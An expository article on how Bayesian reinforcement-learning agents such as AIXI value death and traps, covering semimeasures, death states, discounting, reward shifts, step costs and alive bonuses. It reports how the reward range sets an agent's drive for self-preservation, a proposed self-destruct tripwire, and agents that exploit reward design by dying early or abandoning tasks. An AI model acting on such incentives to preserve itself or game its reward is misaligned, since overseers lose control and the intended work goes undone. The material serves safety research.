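# How a Bayesian agent values death and traps: reward range, bounded rewards and discounting

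## The agent, its rewards and the traps it may meet

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in, revises those probabilities with experience, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Most of its mistakes lose it some reward and time, but a few are permanent. The agent may end up somewhere it can never leave, or something may destroy it, after which it receives no more reward. To maximise expected reward, the agent needs a value for such outcomes, and its behaviour can depend on that value. Much of the theory concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer could run AIXI, but its definition is precise enough to prove theorems about it.

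Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe a small "perilous" environment in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The agent has two actions. Action 1 gives 1 point and is safe. Action 2 gives 2 points, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends for good. Rewards lose half their weight with each step of delay. An agent that always takes action 1 can expect a discounted total of 1, compared with 2/3 for an agent that always takes action 2, so the safe action is better.

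It wins only because, in this calculation, an agent that dies at some step does not collect that step's 2 points. If the points arrived just before death instead, the sum would be 4/3 and the gamble would be the better choice.

### The loop and the value function

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a real-valued reward rₜ. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions move the motors in its limbs and wheels, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

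The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy maps each history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment maps each history and action to probabilities for the next percept. Both may depend on the whole history, because the latest observation may not contain everything the agent needs. Most of the field uses a narrower model, the Markov decision process, in which the latest observation is sufficient, and researchers call it the state.

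Leike describes this picture as dualistic because the agent stands outside the environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. That is accurate for a chess program but not for a real robot, whose computer is part of the world that its actions can damage. The simplification matters for death because an agent in this model has no body that could break, so its destruction can only show up in the percepts it receives or fails to receive.

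Rewards that go on for ever may add up to an infinite total. To prevent this, each step carries a discount weight γₜ, which is never negative, and the weights have a finite sum. The total weight still to come, from step t onward, is

Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …

The most common choice is geometric discounting, where the weight of step t is the t-th power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The total weight from any step onward is 1/(1 − γ) times the weight of that step. With γ = 0.99, the present step and all future steps together weigh 100 times as much as the present step alone. The agent's effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that still matter to it, depends only on γ. Weights can also represent a fixed lifetime if every step after the last one gets weight zero. The reward at step k carries the weight γₖ no matter when the agent considers it, so the agent does not change its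 mind about a trade-off merely because time has passed.

The value V of a policy in an environment, after a given history, is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the weight that remains:

V = (1/Γₜ) × E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …]

Here E is the average over everything that may happen when the agent follows the policy. The division turns a total into a weighted average per step, so if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, V does too. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that without the division, the value of every policy would shrink towards 0 over time, because less and less weight remains. An optimal policy is one that attains the highest possible value after every history.

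V can also be calculated one step at a time. Each possible next percept contributes the reward times its weight, plus the value afterwards times the weight that then remains. V is the average of these contributions over the percepts, divided by Γₜ. This is the Bellman equation, and it is why V is called the recursive value function.

In the perilous environment the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so Γ₁ = 1 and Γ₂ = 1/2. Always taking action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the agent always takes action 2, it collects the reward of step t only if it has survived t coin flips. The terms are then 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on, which sum to 2/3. If it takes action 2 once and action 1 from then on, the Bellman equation gives 1/2 × (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1) = 3/4, which is still less than 1. In each of these sums, rewards collected before death still count, and every step after death adds zero.

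### Acting without knowing the environment

An agent that doesn't know its environment can still compute values if it has beliefs about it. It starts with a class of candidate environments and gives each candidate ν a prior weight w(ν). It predicts the next percept using the Bayesian mixture ξ, which is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. When a percept arrives, the agent computes each candidate's posterior weight by multiplying its current weight by the probability that candidate gave the percept, then dividing by the probability ξ gave it. If one candidate gave the percept a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.3, the ratio of the first candidate's weight to the second's triples. A candidate that gave the percept zero probability ends up with zero weight.

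The value of a policy under the mixture is the average of its values in the candidate environments, weighted by the posterior. A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy that maximizes this average.

Such an agent may well accept a risk of death. Suppose it assigns probability p to the perilous environment and 1 − p to a harmless version in which action 2 gives 2 points and never causes death. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 in the perilous environment and 2 in the harmless one, so its average value is 2 − 4p/3. That exceeds the safe value of 1 whenever p is below 3/4. An agent that is 70% sure that action 2 carries an even chance of death therefore takes it. This choice is rational because the discount weights halve at every step, so the agent has little future reward to lose, and the extra point comes at once.

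Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work with three agents of this general type:

- AIμ knows the true environment, μ, from the beginning. It has nothing to learn and simply maximises value in μ.
- AIξ does not know μ and is Bayes-optimal for a mixture over some countable class of environments.
- AIXI is the AIξ whose class contains every environment that a computer program can approximate from below. Its prior weight for ν is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν.

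Simple environments thus start with far more weight than complicated ones, because ten extra bits of description divide an environment's weight by 1,024. AIXI's class also contains semimeasures, which assign probabilities to the next percept that may sum to less than 1. Formal accounts of death use this shortfall.

The usual theorems assume that the true environment is in the class. For a class as large as AIXI's, this is a weak assumption. The weights are more problematic because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. Leike points out that there are therefore many versions of AIXI, some of them bad, and treats AIXI as an ideal rather than a recipe for building anything.

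### Ergodic environments, regret and traps

Ignorance would be much less dangerous if the agent could repair every mistake. It can do so in an ergodic environment, where it can get from every state to every other. Cohen and colleagues observe that such an environment poses no real danger. Leike defines the term more strictly, calling an environment ergodic if every policy leads from any state to any other in finite expected time, and weakly communicating if, for each pair of states, some policy does so. Neither kind contains traps. An agent that loses an Atari game, long a standard test for learning agents, also gets to play again, unlike a robot that drives off a cliff.

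*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot for which the condition fails. The robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowded area, and on average one trip in 100 ends with somebody there wrecking the robot for good. A safe detour takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the detour 80. But after n trips, the expected total is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) on the direct route and 80n on the detour, so the detour is ahead from the 23rd trip on. The expected total on the direct route never passes 8,910 points, while the total on the detour grows without limit.

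Baumann and colleagues also discuss another meaning of "ergodic", in which a reward process is ergodic if the average over one endless run equals the average over many runs at a single moment. They give the example of a non-ergodic game in which heads adds 50% to the agent's wealth and tails takes away 40%. Mean wealth grows by 5% a round. But an agent that starts with 100 has four equally likely outcomes after two rounds (225, 90, 90 and 36), and only one is a gain. In the long run, almost every agent goes broke. No single toss in this game is irreversible, and for traps, all that matters is which states the agent can still reach.

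Learning theorists measure how bad a trap is by regret, which is the expected total reward of the best policy for the environment minus the expected total reward of the agent. Some regret is unavoidable, since the agent has to learn which environment it is in, but ideally regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. If it grows as the square root of time, an agent that has lost 10 points after 100 steps will have lost 1,000 after a million. Its average loss per step will have dropped from 0.1 to 0.001, and for practical purposes it will have learned the environment. If regret grows linearly, the average loss per step does not approach zero.

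*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once the agent has reached it, forces regret to grow at least linearly. In Kosoy's example, the agent earns 1 point per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. An agent that takes action b at step 10 is about 90 points behind one that never does after 100 steps, and about 990 behind after 1,000.

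Exchanging the two actions gives a mirror-image environment in which b is safe and a leads to the trap. The two environments look identical from the starting state, so the agent must choose its first action without knowing which one it is in. If it chooses a first with probability q, it falls into the trap immediately with probability 1 − q in the original environment and q in the mirror image. Any algorithm therefore has an expected regret of roughly T/2 or more over T steps in at least one of the two environments.

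In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call a similar puzzle "Heaven or Hell". An untried action might lead to paradise, so the agent cannot neglect it, but it might also lead to disaster, so the agent cannot risk it. A Bayes-optimal agent takes whichever action its prior makes more likely to be safe. This choice is best on average over the agent's own beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome in the agent's actual environment.

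Most performance guarantees assume the puzzle away. According to Plaut and colleagues, nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error, for instance because someone resets it from time to time. A less obvious way to avoid the puzzle is to judge the agent only from its current situation. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, since no available action would do any better. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about asymptotic optimality, which requires that the agent's value approach the best value still available. Once an agent is in a trap, it is acting optimally by this standard.

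Kosoy and Plaut's group both give the agent access to outside knowledge instead. Kosoy's agent can hand a decision to an advisor who never enters traps and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. With this advisor, the agent achieves sublinear regret when there are finitely many possible environments, states and actions. Plaut and colleagues obtain sublinear regret with infinitely many states, for an agent that consults a mentor less and less often. They have to assume that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones, and they measure its regret against the mentor's performance.

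A trap is a set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which it does much worse than it could have done outside. The second condition matters because regret compares the agent with the best policy for the same environment. Heaven in the puzzle is not a trap, because an agent that cannot leave it loses nothing. A dismal state that every policy reaches equally soon is not a trap either, because the best policy does no better.

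In Kosoy's trap the agent still receives a reward at every step, but the reward is 0. The agent goes on acting, its history gets longer, and it can find out where it is. By contrast, an agent that dies in Martin and colleagues' sense receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. A policy takes as input a history that ends in a percept, so without a new percept it has no input. Cohen and colleagues allow a looser reading of "destruction", in which all future rewards are 0 or the percepts no longer depend on the actions. A destroyed agent in this looser sense may still receive percepts, as it would in a trap.

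In a trap, the agent still receives a reward at each step, which the designer can inspect and change. After death it receives none, so the value its calculation gives to being dead, called the death value, must come from an explicit decision or from the formula for V, where it is easy to overlook.

### Shifting and scaling the rewards

Rewards have no natural unit or zero, which ordinarily does no harm. If a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number c and adds the same constant d, the best policy stays the best. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives a short proof from the linearity of expectation, since the average of cr + d is c times the average of r, plus d. Every policy's value changes from V to cV + d, and because c is positive, the policies keep their order.

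In the harmless twin of the perilous environment, for example, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these values to −2 and −1, so action 2 is still better by 1. Leike uses the rule to justify working only with rewards between 0 and 1. He requires the environment to be a probability measure, so that the probabilities of the possible next percepts always sum to 1, and the rule can fail when termination is possible.

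## Representing death in the agent's model

If an environment is a probability measure, another percept follows every action and the interaction never ends. A designer who wants the agent to account for its own death therefore has to change the model. Martin and colleagues define two ways to do this. The environment can be a semimeasure, whose missing probability is the probability of death, or the agent can enter a death state, where it receives the same percept and reward forever.

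### Death as missing probability

Suppose that, after some history and action, an environment produces percept A with probability 0.6 and percept B with probability 0.3, and that it has no other percepts. The missing 0.1 is the measure loss at that step. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, the measure loss is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over all percepts e. On this definition, an agent dies at step t if the environment does not produce the percept eₜ, and the measure loss is the probability that this happens.

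The measure loss is conditional on the agent having survived until now. If it is 0.1 at every step, the agent survives ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and dies exactly at step 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The loss can also depend on the agent's actions. In the perilous environment, it is 1/2 after action 2 and 0 after action 1. Martin and colleagues point out that the definition is general, because for any sequence of death probabilities, infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those measure losses.

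A semimeasure can also be defined by giving, for each string x, the probability that the sequence starts with x. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with the symbols 0 and 1 and no actions. The empty string has probability 1, and every other string of length n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The strings "0" and "1" have probability 1/4 each, so half of the probability is missing at the first step. The strings "00" and "01" have probability 1/8 each, which adds up to the 1/4 of "0", and the same holds for longer strings, so no more probability is lost after the first step. With probability 1/2 the sequence never starts, and otherwise it goes on forever like the tosses of a fair coin.

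The missing probability does not determine whether the environment ended or the agent died, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) allows both readings. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, let the policy be a semimeasure as well. They interpret the policy's failure to produce an action as the agent ceasing to exist, and the environment's failure to produce a percept as the world ending, and the agent with it. The cause does not affect the agent's rewards, because none follow in either case.

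### Why universal agents use semimeasures

AIXI's designer cannot make the probabilities add up to 1, as a designer would in most applications, because AIXI's candidate environments are programs and some programs stop producing percepts. They may halt, or they may loop forever without writing anything more.

The class must include the defective programs along with the good ones because, as Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can determine which programs compute probability measures. A program that has written nothing for a million steps may write its next symbol one step later, or never. Determining which will happen is a form of the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which provably no algorithm can solve for every program.

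An algorithm can approximate the probabilities from below. It runs all the programs for longer and longer, and raises its estimate for a string whenever another program produces that string. The estimates never fall, and they converge to the true probability, although nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. A function that can be approximated this way is called "lower semicomputable". Programs that stop writing forever add nothing to the estimates for longer strings, and their share of the probability is the measure loss.

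Semimeasures are worth using because they allow a universal predictor. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), the class of semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below contains universal members, which dominate every other member. A predictor dominates a candidate if it gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the candidate gives it. If the fraction is 1/1,024, the universal predictor needs at most ten more bits than the candidate to encode any sequence, however long. Martin and colleagues note that the halting problem rules out a lower semicomputable proper measure that is universal for all computable measures.

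Solomonoff normalisation can still repair the probabilities afterwards by dividing each of them by their sum, so that 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3, but this deletes death from the model. It also makes the prior harder to compute. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists the normalised version of Solomonoff's prior as one that no algorithm can approximate from below.

The measure loss of the Bayesian mixture ξ is the sum of its candidates' losses, each weighted by the candidate's posterior weight. If candidates that are certain to stop at the next step hold 2% of the weight, and all the others are certain to continue, the measure loss of ξ is 0.02. AIXI can therefore assign a positive probability to its death even when its true environment never ends.

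### The death state and Theorem 5

AIXI's environments don't need to have states, so Martin and colleagues define the death state through a death percept, eᵈ, which consists of an observation and a reward rᵈ. The agent is in the death state if the environment returns eᵈ with probability 1 now and at every later step, whatever the agent does. The agent still acts, but its actions have no effect, so the observation in eᵈ doesn't matter. The reward rᵈ affects the value of every plan that might lead to death.

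An environment could have a death state and measure loss as well, which looks like two different ways to die. For an agent that maximises value, they turn out to be the same thing if rᵈ is 0. To prove this, Martin and colleagues take an arbitrary environment μ and construct an equivalent one, μ′, with a death state:

- They add the death percept eᵈ, which is not among the percepts of μ, and give it a reward of 0.
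- Each ordinary percept keeps the probability it has in μ.
- The death percept receives the measure loss of μ as its probability.
- Once eᵈ has appeared, it appears at every later step with probability 1.

In the example above, A keeps its 0.6, B keeps its 0.3, and eᵈ gets 0.1. The probabilities now sum to 1 after every history, so μ′ is a probability measure. Meulemans and colleagues do the same with an extra symbol, ⊥, for sequences that contain no rewards. Completing the probabilities this way implies nothing about the agent's behaviour until eᵈ is given a reward of 0.

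Theorem 5 in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* states that every policy has the same value in μ and in μ′, after any history in which the agent is still alive. The value in μ′ is a sum with one term for each future step k and each string of percepts from now until step k. The term is the weight γₖ times the reward rₖ times the probability of the string. There are two cases:

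- If the string ends in an ordinary percept, all its earlier percepts are ordinary too, because nothing but eᵈ can follow eᵈ. The string then has the same probability in both environments, so the term is the same.
- If the string ends in eᵈ, the reward at step k is 0, and so is the term.

The remaining sum equals the sum for μ, and the two stay equal when both are divided by Γₜ, the total weight still to come. This holds for every policy, so the same policies are best in both environments.

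A designer who uses a semimeasure μ with the recursive value function implicitly gives death a value of 0, even if they never thought about death and μ itself doesn't specify that value. Death is then as bad as the worst possible life if ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and better than any life if they are all negative.

Giving death a value of 0 can have opposite effects on two agents in the same world. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) simulate a small grid with two uncertain food sources, where an agent that runs out of energy can never move again. One of their agents tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible. Its values are never negative, so a value of 0 for starvation is the lowest possible, and the agent looks for food. Another follows active inference, a theory on which an agent minimises a quantity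 called expected free energy. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote warn that with a terminal value of 0, this agent would do well to starve, because living would keep adding to the quantity it minimises while death would add nothing.

### Rewards earned before death

The proof of Theorem 5 relies on the recursive value function, in which a reward counts if the agent is alive to receive it. Hutter originally defined value for an agent with an infinite horizon using what Leike and Hutter call the iterative value function. This function multiplies the total reward of each history that reaches step m by that history's probability, sums the results, and lets m grow without limit. Once m passes the step at which a history ends, that history and all its rewards drop out of the sum. As Leike and Hutter put it, this value function "conditions on surviving forever".

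Take an agent that earns 1, then 1 again, and then dies. Without discounting, the two calculations go as follows:

| Horizon m | Recursive value function | Iterative value function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 and beyond | 2 | 0 |

The agent's value is 2 under the recursive version and 0 under the iterative version. Meulemans and colleagues, who use the recursive version, also illustrate the difference with an agent that dies after two steps. They mention that a 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues has the iterative formula, so a designer who copies a definition from the literature should check which version it is. The notation doesn't identify the version, because Leike and Hutter write V for the iterative value and W for the recursive one, while Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses the letters the other way round.

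Under the iterative formula, an agent that dies loses its future reward and also everything it has earned since the moment of evaluation. Leike and Hutter prove that such an agent can fail to maximise its expected reward. In their example, the agent chooses once between two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward ε, and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. The iterative value of α is 0, so the agent takes β. With ε = 0.01, it gives up 99% of the reward it could have had.

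An unavoidable small risk is even more damaging. If every action carries at least a 0.1% risk of death, the probability of living forever is zero. Every policy then has an iterative value of 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Good policies still have higher recursive values than bad ones, because the recursive value function weights each reward by the probability that the agent lives to collect it.

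An agent using the iterative formula can also abandon its own plans. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 at step 1 and then chooses between two actions. The safe action gives 0.2, while the risky one gives 0.6 with probability 1/2 and otherwise kills the agent before it receives anything more. No other rewards follow, and there is no discounting. Before step 1, the safe plan is worth 1.2 and the risky plan (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, because the formula counts the first reward as lost too if the agent dies. After step 1, that reward no longer counts, so the risky action is worth more, at 0.3 compared with 0.2. Under the recursive value function, the risky action is worth more at both times, at 1.3 compared with 1.2 beforehand and 0.3 compared with 0.2 afterwards.

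Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive version for another reason, computability. They decline to discuss whether an environment could really end. If rewards are never negative, the recursive sum never shrinks as the horizon moves out, which makes it easier to approximate. They show that an algorithm can then approximate an AIXI that comes within any chosen margin of the best value. The algorithm keeps revising its choice of action and eventually settles on a good one, though nobody knows when it has. For the iterative version, they construct an AIXI that no such algorithm can approximate.

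When the environment is a probability measure, every history is infinite and the two formulas agree. They therefore also agree in μ′, where death is an explicit state. An agent that earns 1 twice and then dies receives 0 forever after, and both formulas give a value of 2.

### Choosing a representation

The main advantage of an explicit death state is that the designer can set its reward and check whether it is right. In the perilous environment, an agent that always takes action 2 is dead by step k with probability 1 − 1/2ᵏ. If each step in the death state gives a reward of rᵈ, this policy has value 2/3 + (2/3)rᵈ, compared with 1 for always taking action 1. At rᵈ = 0, always taking action 1 is better by 1/3. At rᵈ = −1, always taking action 2 has value 0, so the difference grows to 1. If rᵈ is above 1/2, always taking action 2 is better. A death state also makes the environment a probability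 measure, so adding a constant to all rewards, including rᵈ, does not change the best policy.

In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) lists a death state (an absorbing termination percept) as one possible way to handle missing probability in AIXI, but warns that it changes the formal environment, so the assumptions about the mixture and about domination need checking again. They can fail on computability. The probability of eᵈ is 1 minus a sum that an algorithm approaches from below, so the algorithm's estimates of that probability fall over time instead of rising. Leike and Hutter point out that every lower semicomputable measure is computable, so if μ is lower semicomputable but not computable, μ′ lies outside AIXI's class. Theorem 5 still holds for μ′, because it compares values and does not depend on computability. But the designer cannot replace each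 candidate with its death-state version and keep the old guarantees without checking them again.

Measure loss avoids this problem because nobody has to specify which events destroy the agent or what the death percept looks like. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly, let alone in a form its designers could read. This simplifies the agent's calculations but makes them harder to inspect. The approach also depends on interpreting the missing probability as death, when it might only reflect the agent's ignorance.

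A designer can keep measure loss and still choose the value of death. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study a cautious variant of AIXI that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, for some large number L. Its candidate environments are semimeasures, so the reward at some future step may be undefined. They set undefined rewards to 0 "for simplicity", and expect their results to hold for any default between −L and 1. They also describe a version in which all modelled rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the default is −L. Missing probability then has the same effect as a "hell" state that gives reward −L forever, although no candidate environment contains such a state.

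## Setting the zero point of reward

A designer who models death only as missing probability gives death a value of 0. Whether the agent then avoids death depends on whether its other options are worth more or less than 0. Martin and colleagues prove one theorem for rewards that are never negative and another for rewards that are always negative. Both apply to AIμ, the agent that knows its true environment, when at least one of its actions would certainly kill it immediately.

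### AIμ and certain death

Both proofs use Lemma 6, which states that an action with a measure loss of 1 has a value of 0. If the measure loss is 1, the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to 0. Probabilities can't be negative, so each of them is 0. Every term in the Bellman equation's sum is therefore 0, so the action's value is 0 whatever policy the agent would have followed afterwards.

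Martin and colleagues also assume that after every history, at least one action has a value other than 0. Otherwise all actions would be equally good and the agent would have nothing to decide.

Theorem 7 states that if rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. The proof takes four steps:

1. By Lemma 6, the fatal action has value 0.
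2. By assumption, some other action has a value that isn't 0.
3. No reward is negative, so no value can be negative, and the value of that other action must be positive.
4. AIμ takes only actions with the highest value, so it doesn't take the fatal one.

Theorem 8 states that if rewards are bounded and always negative, and a fatal action is available, AIμ will take a fatal action. A fatal action has a value of exactly 0. Any other action has a negative value, because it leaves some chance of receiving another percept, which brings a negative reward, and all later rewards are negative too.

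Martin and colleagues introduce Theorem 8 as a result about "non-positive" rewards and illustrate it with the range from −1 to 0, but the theorem requires negative rewards. The difference matters when a reward can be exactly 0. Suppose AIμ can kill itself, idle forever at 0 per step, or work forever at −1 per step. The assumption holds because working has a nonzero value. But killing itself and idling are both worth 0, so AIμ may choose either. No such tie can arise under Theorem 7, where the assumption guarantees an action worth more than 0.

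Neither theorem covers gambles. Suppose a safe action gives 0.001 at every step, while a risky one kills the agent with probability 99% and otherwise gives 1. If rewards lose half their weight with each step, always taking the safe action is worth 0.001. Taking the risky action once and the safe action from then on is worth 0.01 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.001), or about 0.005, so AIμ takes the risk even though no reward is negative.

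Theorem 8 doesn't imply that AIμ will seek death, either. Suppose each step alive gives a reward of −0.01, and the nearest fatal action is one step away and gives a reward of −1. Staying alive is then worth −0.01 and dying is worth −0.5, so AIμ stays alive.

AIXI never meets the condition of either theorem. Its mixture always gives some weight to environments in which it survives the next step, so the measure loss it expects is always below 1. That loss may still be very close to 1, in which case the action's value is very close to 0.

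### Adding a constant to every reward

The two theorems are extreme cases of a more general rule. Let Sₖ be the probability that, under a given policy, the agent is alive to receive the percept of step k. The policy's discounted lifetime from step t onward is

D = γₜSₜ + γₜ₊₁Sₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂Sₜ₊₂ + …

This is the expected number of steps the agent stays alive, with each step weighted by its discount. If the designer adds a constant c to every reward, the agent collects an extra c at each step it lives to see, and nothing after that. Its expected discounted total changes by cD. V is that total divided by Γₜ, so

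new V = old V + cD/Γₜ

In an environment that never ends, every Sₖ is 1 and D equals Γₜ, so every policy gains c and the policies keep their order. If some policies keep the agent alive longer than others, a positive c favours those policies and a negative c favours the ones under which the agent dies sooner. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number has no such effect, because the value of death is 0 both before and after.

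Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment shows how little it takes to reverse a choice. Action 1 safely gives 1 point, and action 2 gives 2 points with a one-half chance of termination each time. Γ₁ is 1 here, so the formula is simply V + cD. An agent that always takes action 1 lives forever, so D = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the percept of step k with probability 1/2ᵏ, and that step has weight 1/2ᵏ, so D = 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Adding the same constant to both rewards gives these values:

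| Constant added | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | action 1 |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | action 1 |
| −1/2 | 1/2 and 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | tie |
| −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | action 2 |
| −3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | action 2 |

After the designer subtracts 1, the safe life and death are both worth 0, so the agent loses nothing by dying. The choice reverses once the designer subtracts more than 1/2. The threshold is the same with an explicit death state, where the agent prefers action 2 when the death reward rᵈ is above 1/2. Lowering the rewards of life by 1/2 therefore has the same effect on the choice as raising the death reward by 1/2.

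A trap behaves differently because its rewards shift with all the others. Suppose the bad outcome of action 2 sends the agent to a trap that gives 0 at every step. By Theorem 5, which equates measure loss with a death state whose reward is 0, the two policies are still worth 1 and 2/3. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the trap gives −1. Always taking action 2 is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3, compared with 0 for always taking action 1. The safe policy is still ahead by 1/3, as before.

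A designer who wants to shift rewards therefore has to know whether a disaster ends the interaction or lets it continue with poor rewards. The same broken robot may count as dead in a simulator that stops when the robot falls, and as trapped in one that leaves it on the ground collecting rewards.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the reward range determines how strongly a universal agent tries to preserve itself, and they suggest using the range as a tripwire that would make a dangerously capable agent destroy itself. The range alone determines the agent's attitude to death only if all rewards have the same sign.

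### Rewards of both signs

If rewards range from −1 to 1, neither theorem applies. Certain death still has value 0 by Lemma 6, so AIμ takes a fatal action when every alternative in its present situation has an expected value below 0, and avoids it when at least one has an expected value above 0.

For example, suppose that the agent can die now or live through n steps at −1 and then receive 1 at every step forever. With geometric discounting, the second option is worth

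−(1 − γⁿ) + γⁿ = 2γⁿ − 1

This is positive only if γⁿ > 1/2. With γ = 0.99, the agent will endure 68 bad steps for an endless good life but prefers to die if there are 69. With γ = 0.9, it will endure only 6. An impatient agent is more willing to die here because the bad steps come first.

The designer can prevent this by adding 1 to every reward, which changes the range to 0 to 2. The agent then endures any number of bad steps. With γ = 0.99 and 100 bad steps, the value of living rises from −0.27 to 0.73. But the agent now also values even the worst possible life, one that never improves, at least as highly as death. A designer might accept that for a delivery robot but not for an agent that does damage at every step it spends in a bad state.

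### Step costs and alive bonuses

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem, even without semimeasures. Researchers usually train agents in episodes, which end when the agent reaches a goal, fails or runs out of time. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) describes the usual convention, in which the agent enters an absorbing state after the last step and receives a reward of 0 forever. This is a death state with a reward of 0, and the agent enters it whether it succeeded or failed.

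Designers often add a constant to the reward at each step of an episode. A step cost is a negative constant that is meant to make the agent hurry. An alive bonus is a positive constant that is meant to keep it from falling over. Suppose an agent is 50 steps from a goal that is worth 60 and ends the episode. It could instead step off a ledge at once, which also ends the episode and pays nothing, or stand still forever. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted totals are:

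| Reward per step | Walk to the goal | Stand still | Step off the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.2 | −100 | 0 |
| 0 | 36.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 75.8 | 100 | 0 |

The best policy is to step off the ledge under the step cost and to stand still under the alive bonus. The agent walks to the goal only if the constant is between about −0.92 and 0.6, and the designer may not know that this range exists. A penalty above 3.2 for falling would also fix the problem with the step cost, because it makes walking better than falling, but it would not stop the agent from standing still under the alive bonus.

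Irpan (2018) describes a colleague who was teaching an agent to navigate a room. The episode ended without a penalty if the agent went out of bounds. Positive reward was hard to find and negative reward was plentiful, so the agent "learned to be suicidal". Irpan heard the story second-hand and hadn't seen a video of it, but found it plausible.

An agent may die early even when its reward function is sound. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which presents a teaching tool for reinforcement learning, uses a small grid with a step penalty, where the shortest path to a pit takes four steps and the path to the goal takes eight. With a discount factor of 0.95, ending in the pit becomes optimal only if its reward exceeds 7.774. (A goal reward of 10 and a penalty of 0.1 per step give this threshold.) When the pit's reward was 5, walking to the goal was still optimal, but the agent ended in the pit in all ten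 runs. It reached the nearby pit so early in each episode that it rarely discovered the goal.

In the same layout, with the goal reward still at 10, a pit with zero reward becomes the best destination once the penalty per step exceeds about 2.2. The agent would then behave as it did in the ten runs, but it would have learned its task correctly. *Q-Learning Lab* recommends comparing the learned policy with the exact optimal policy to tell the two cases apart.

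Language and image models can end an episode by declaring that they have finished. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with a model that can repair an image over several rounds and stop at any round. In the first version, stopping on an incorrect image incurred a penalty of 0.5, and stopping on a correct one added nothing to the final image's quality score. The second version added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty of 0.5 for editing one, which lowered the confidence at which stopping broke even from 1.0 to 0.5. Both versions were trained for 500 updates from the same starting model, with the same prompts and random seed. The model trained on the second version stopped on 112 incorrect images, which made up all but 4 of its final failures. Its accuracy was 79, compared with 82 for the first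 version. One seed is weak evidence for the size of the difference, but premature stops like these are the expected result of a lower threshold.

A penalty on long work can cause the same behaviour. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a controller that decides how long a language model reasons about a question. If the reward consists only of a bonus for a correct answer and a penalty for going over budget, the controller can avoid the penalty by giving up on questions it hasn't solved. The paper's remedy is to also penalise wrong answers that leave part of the budget unused.

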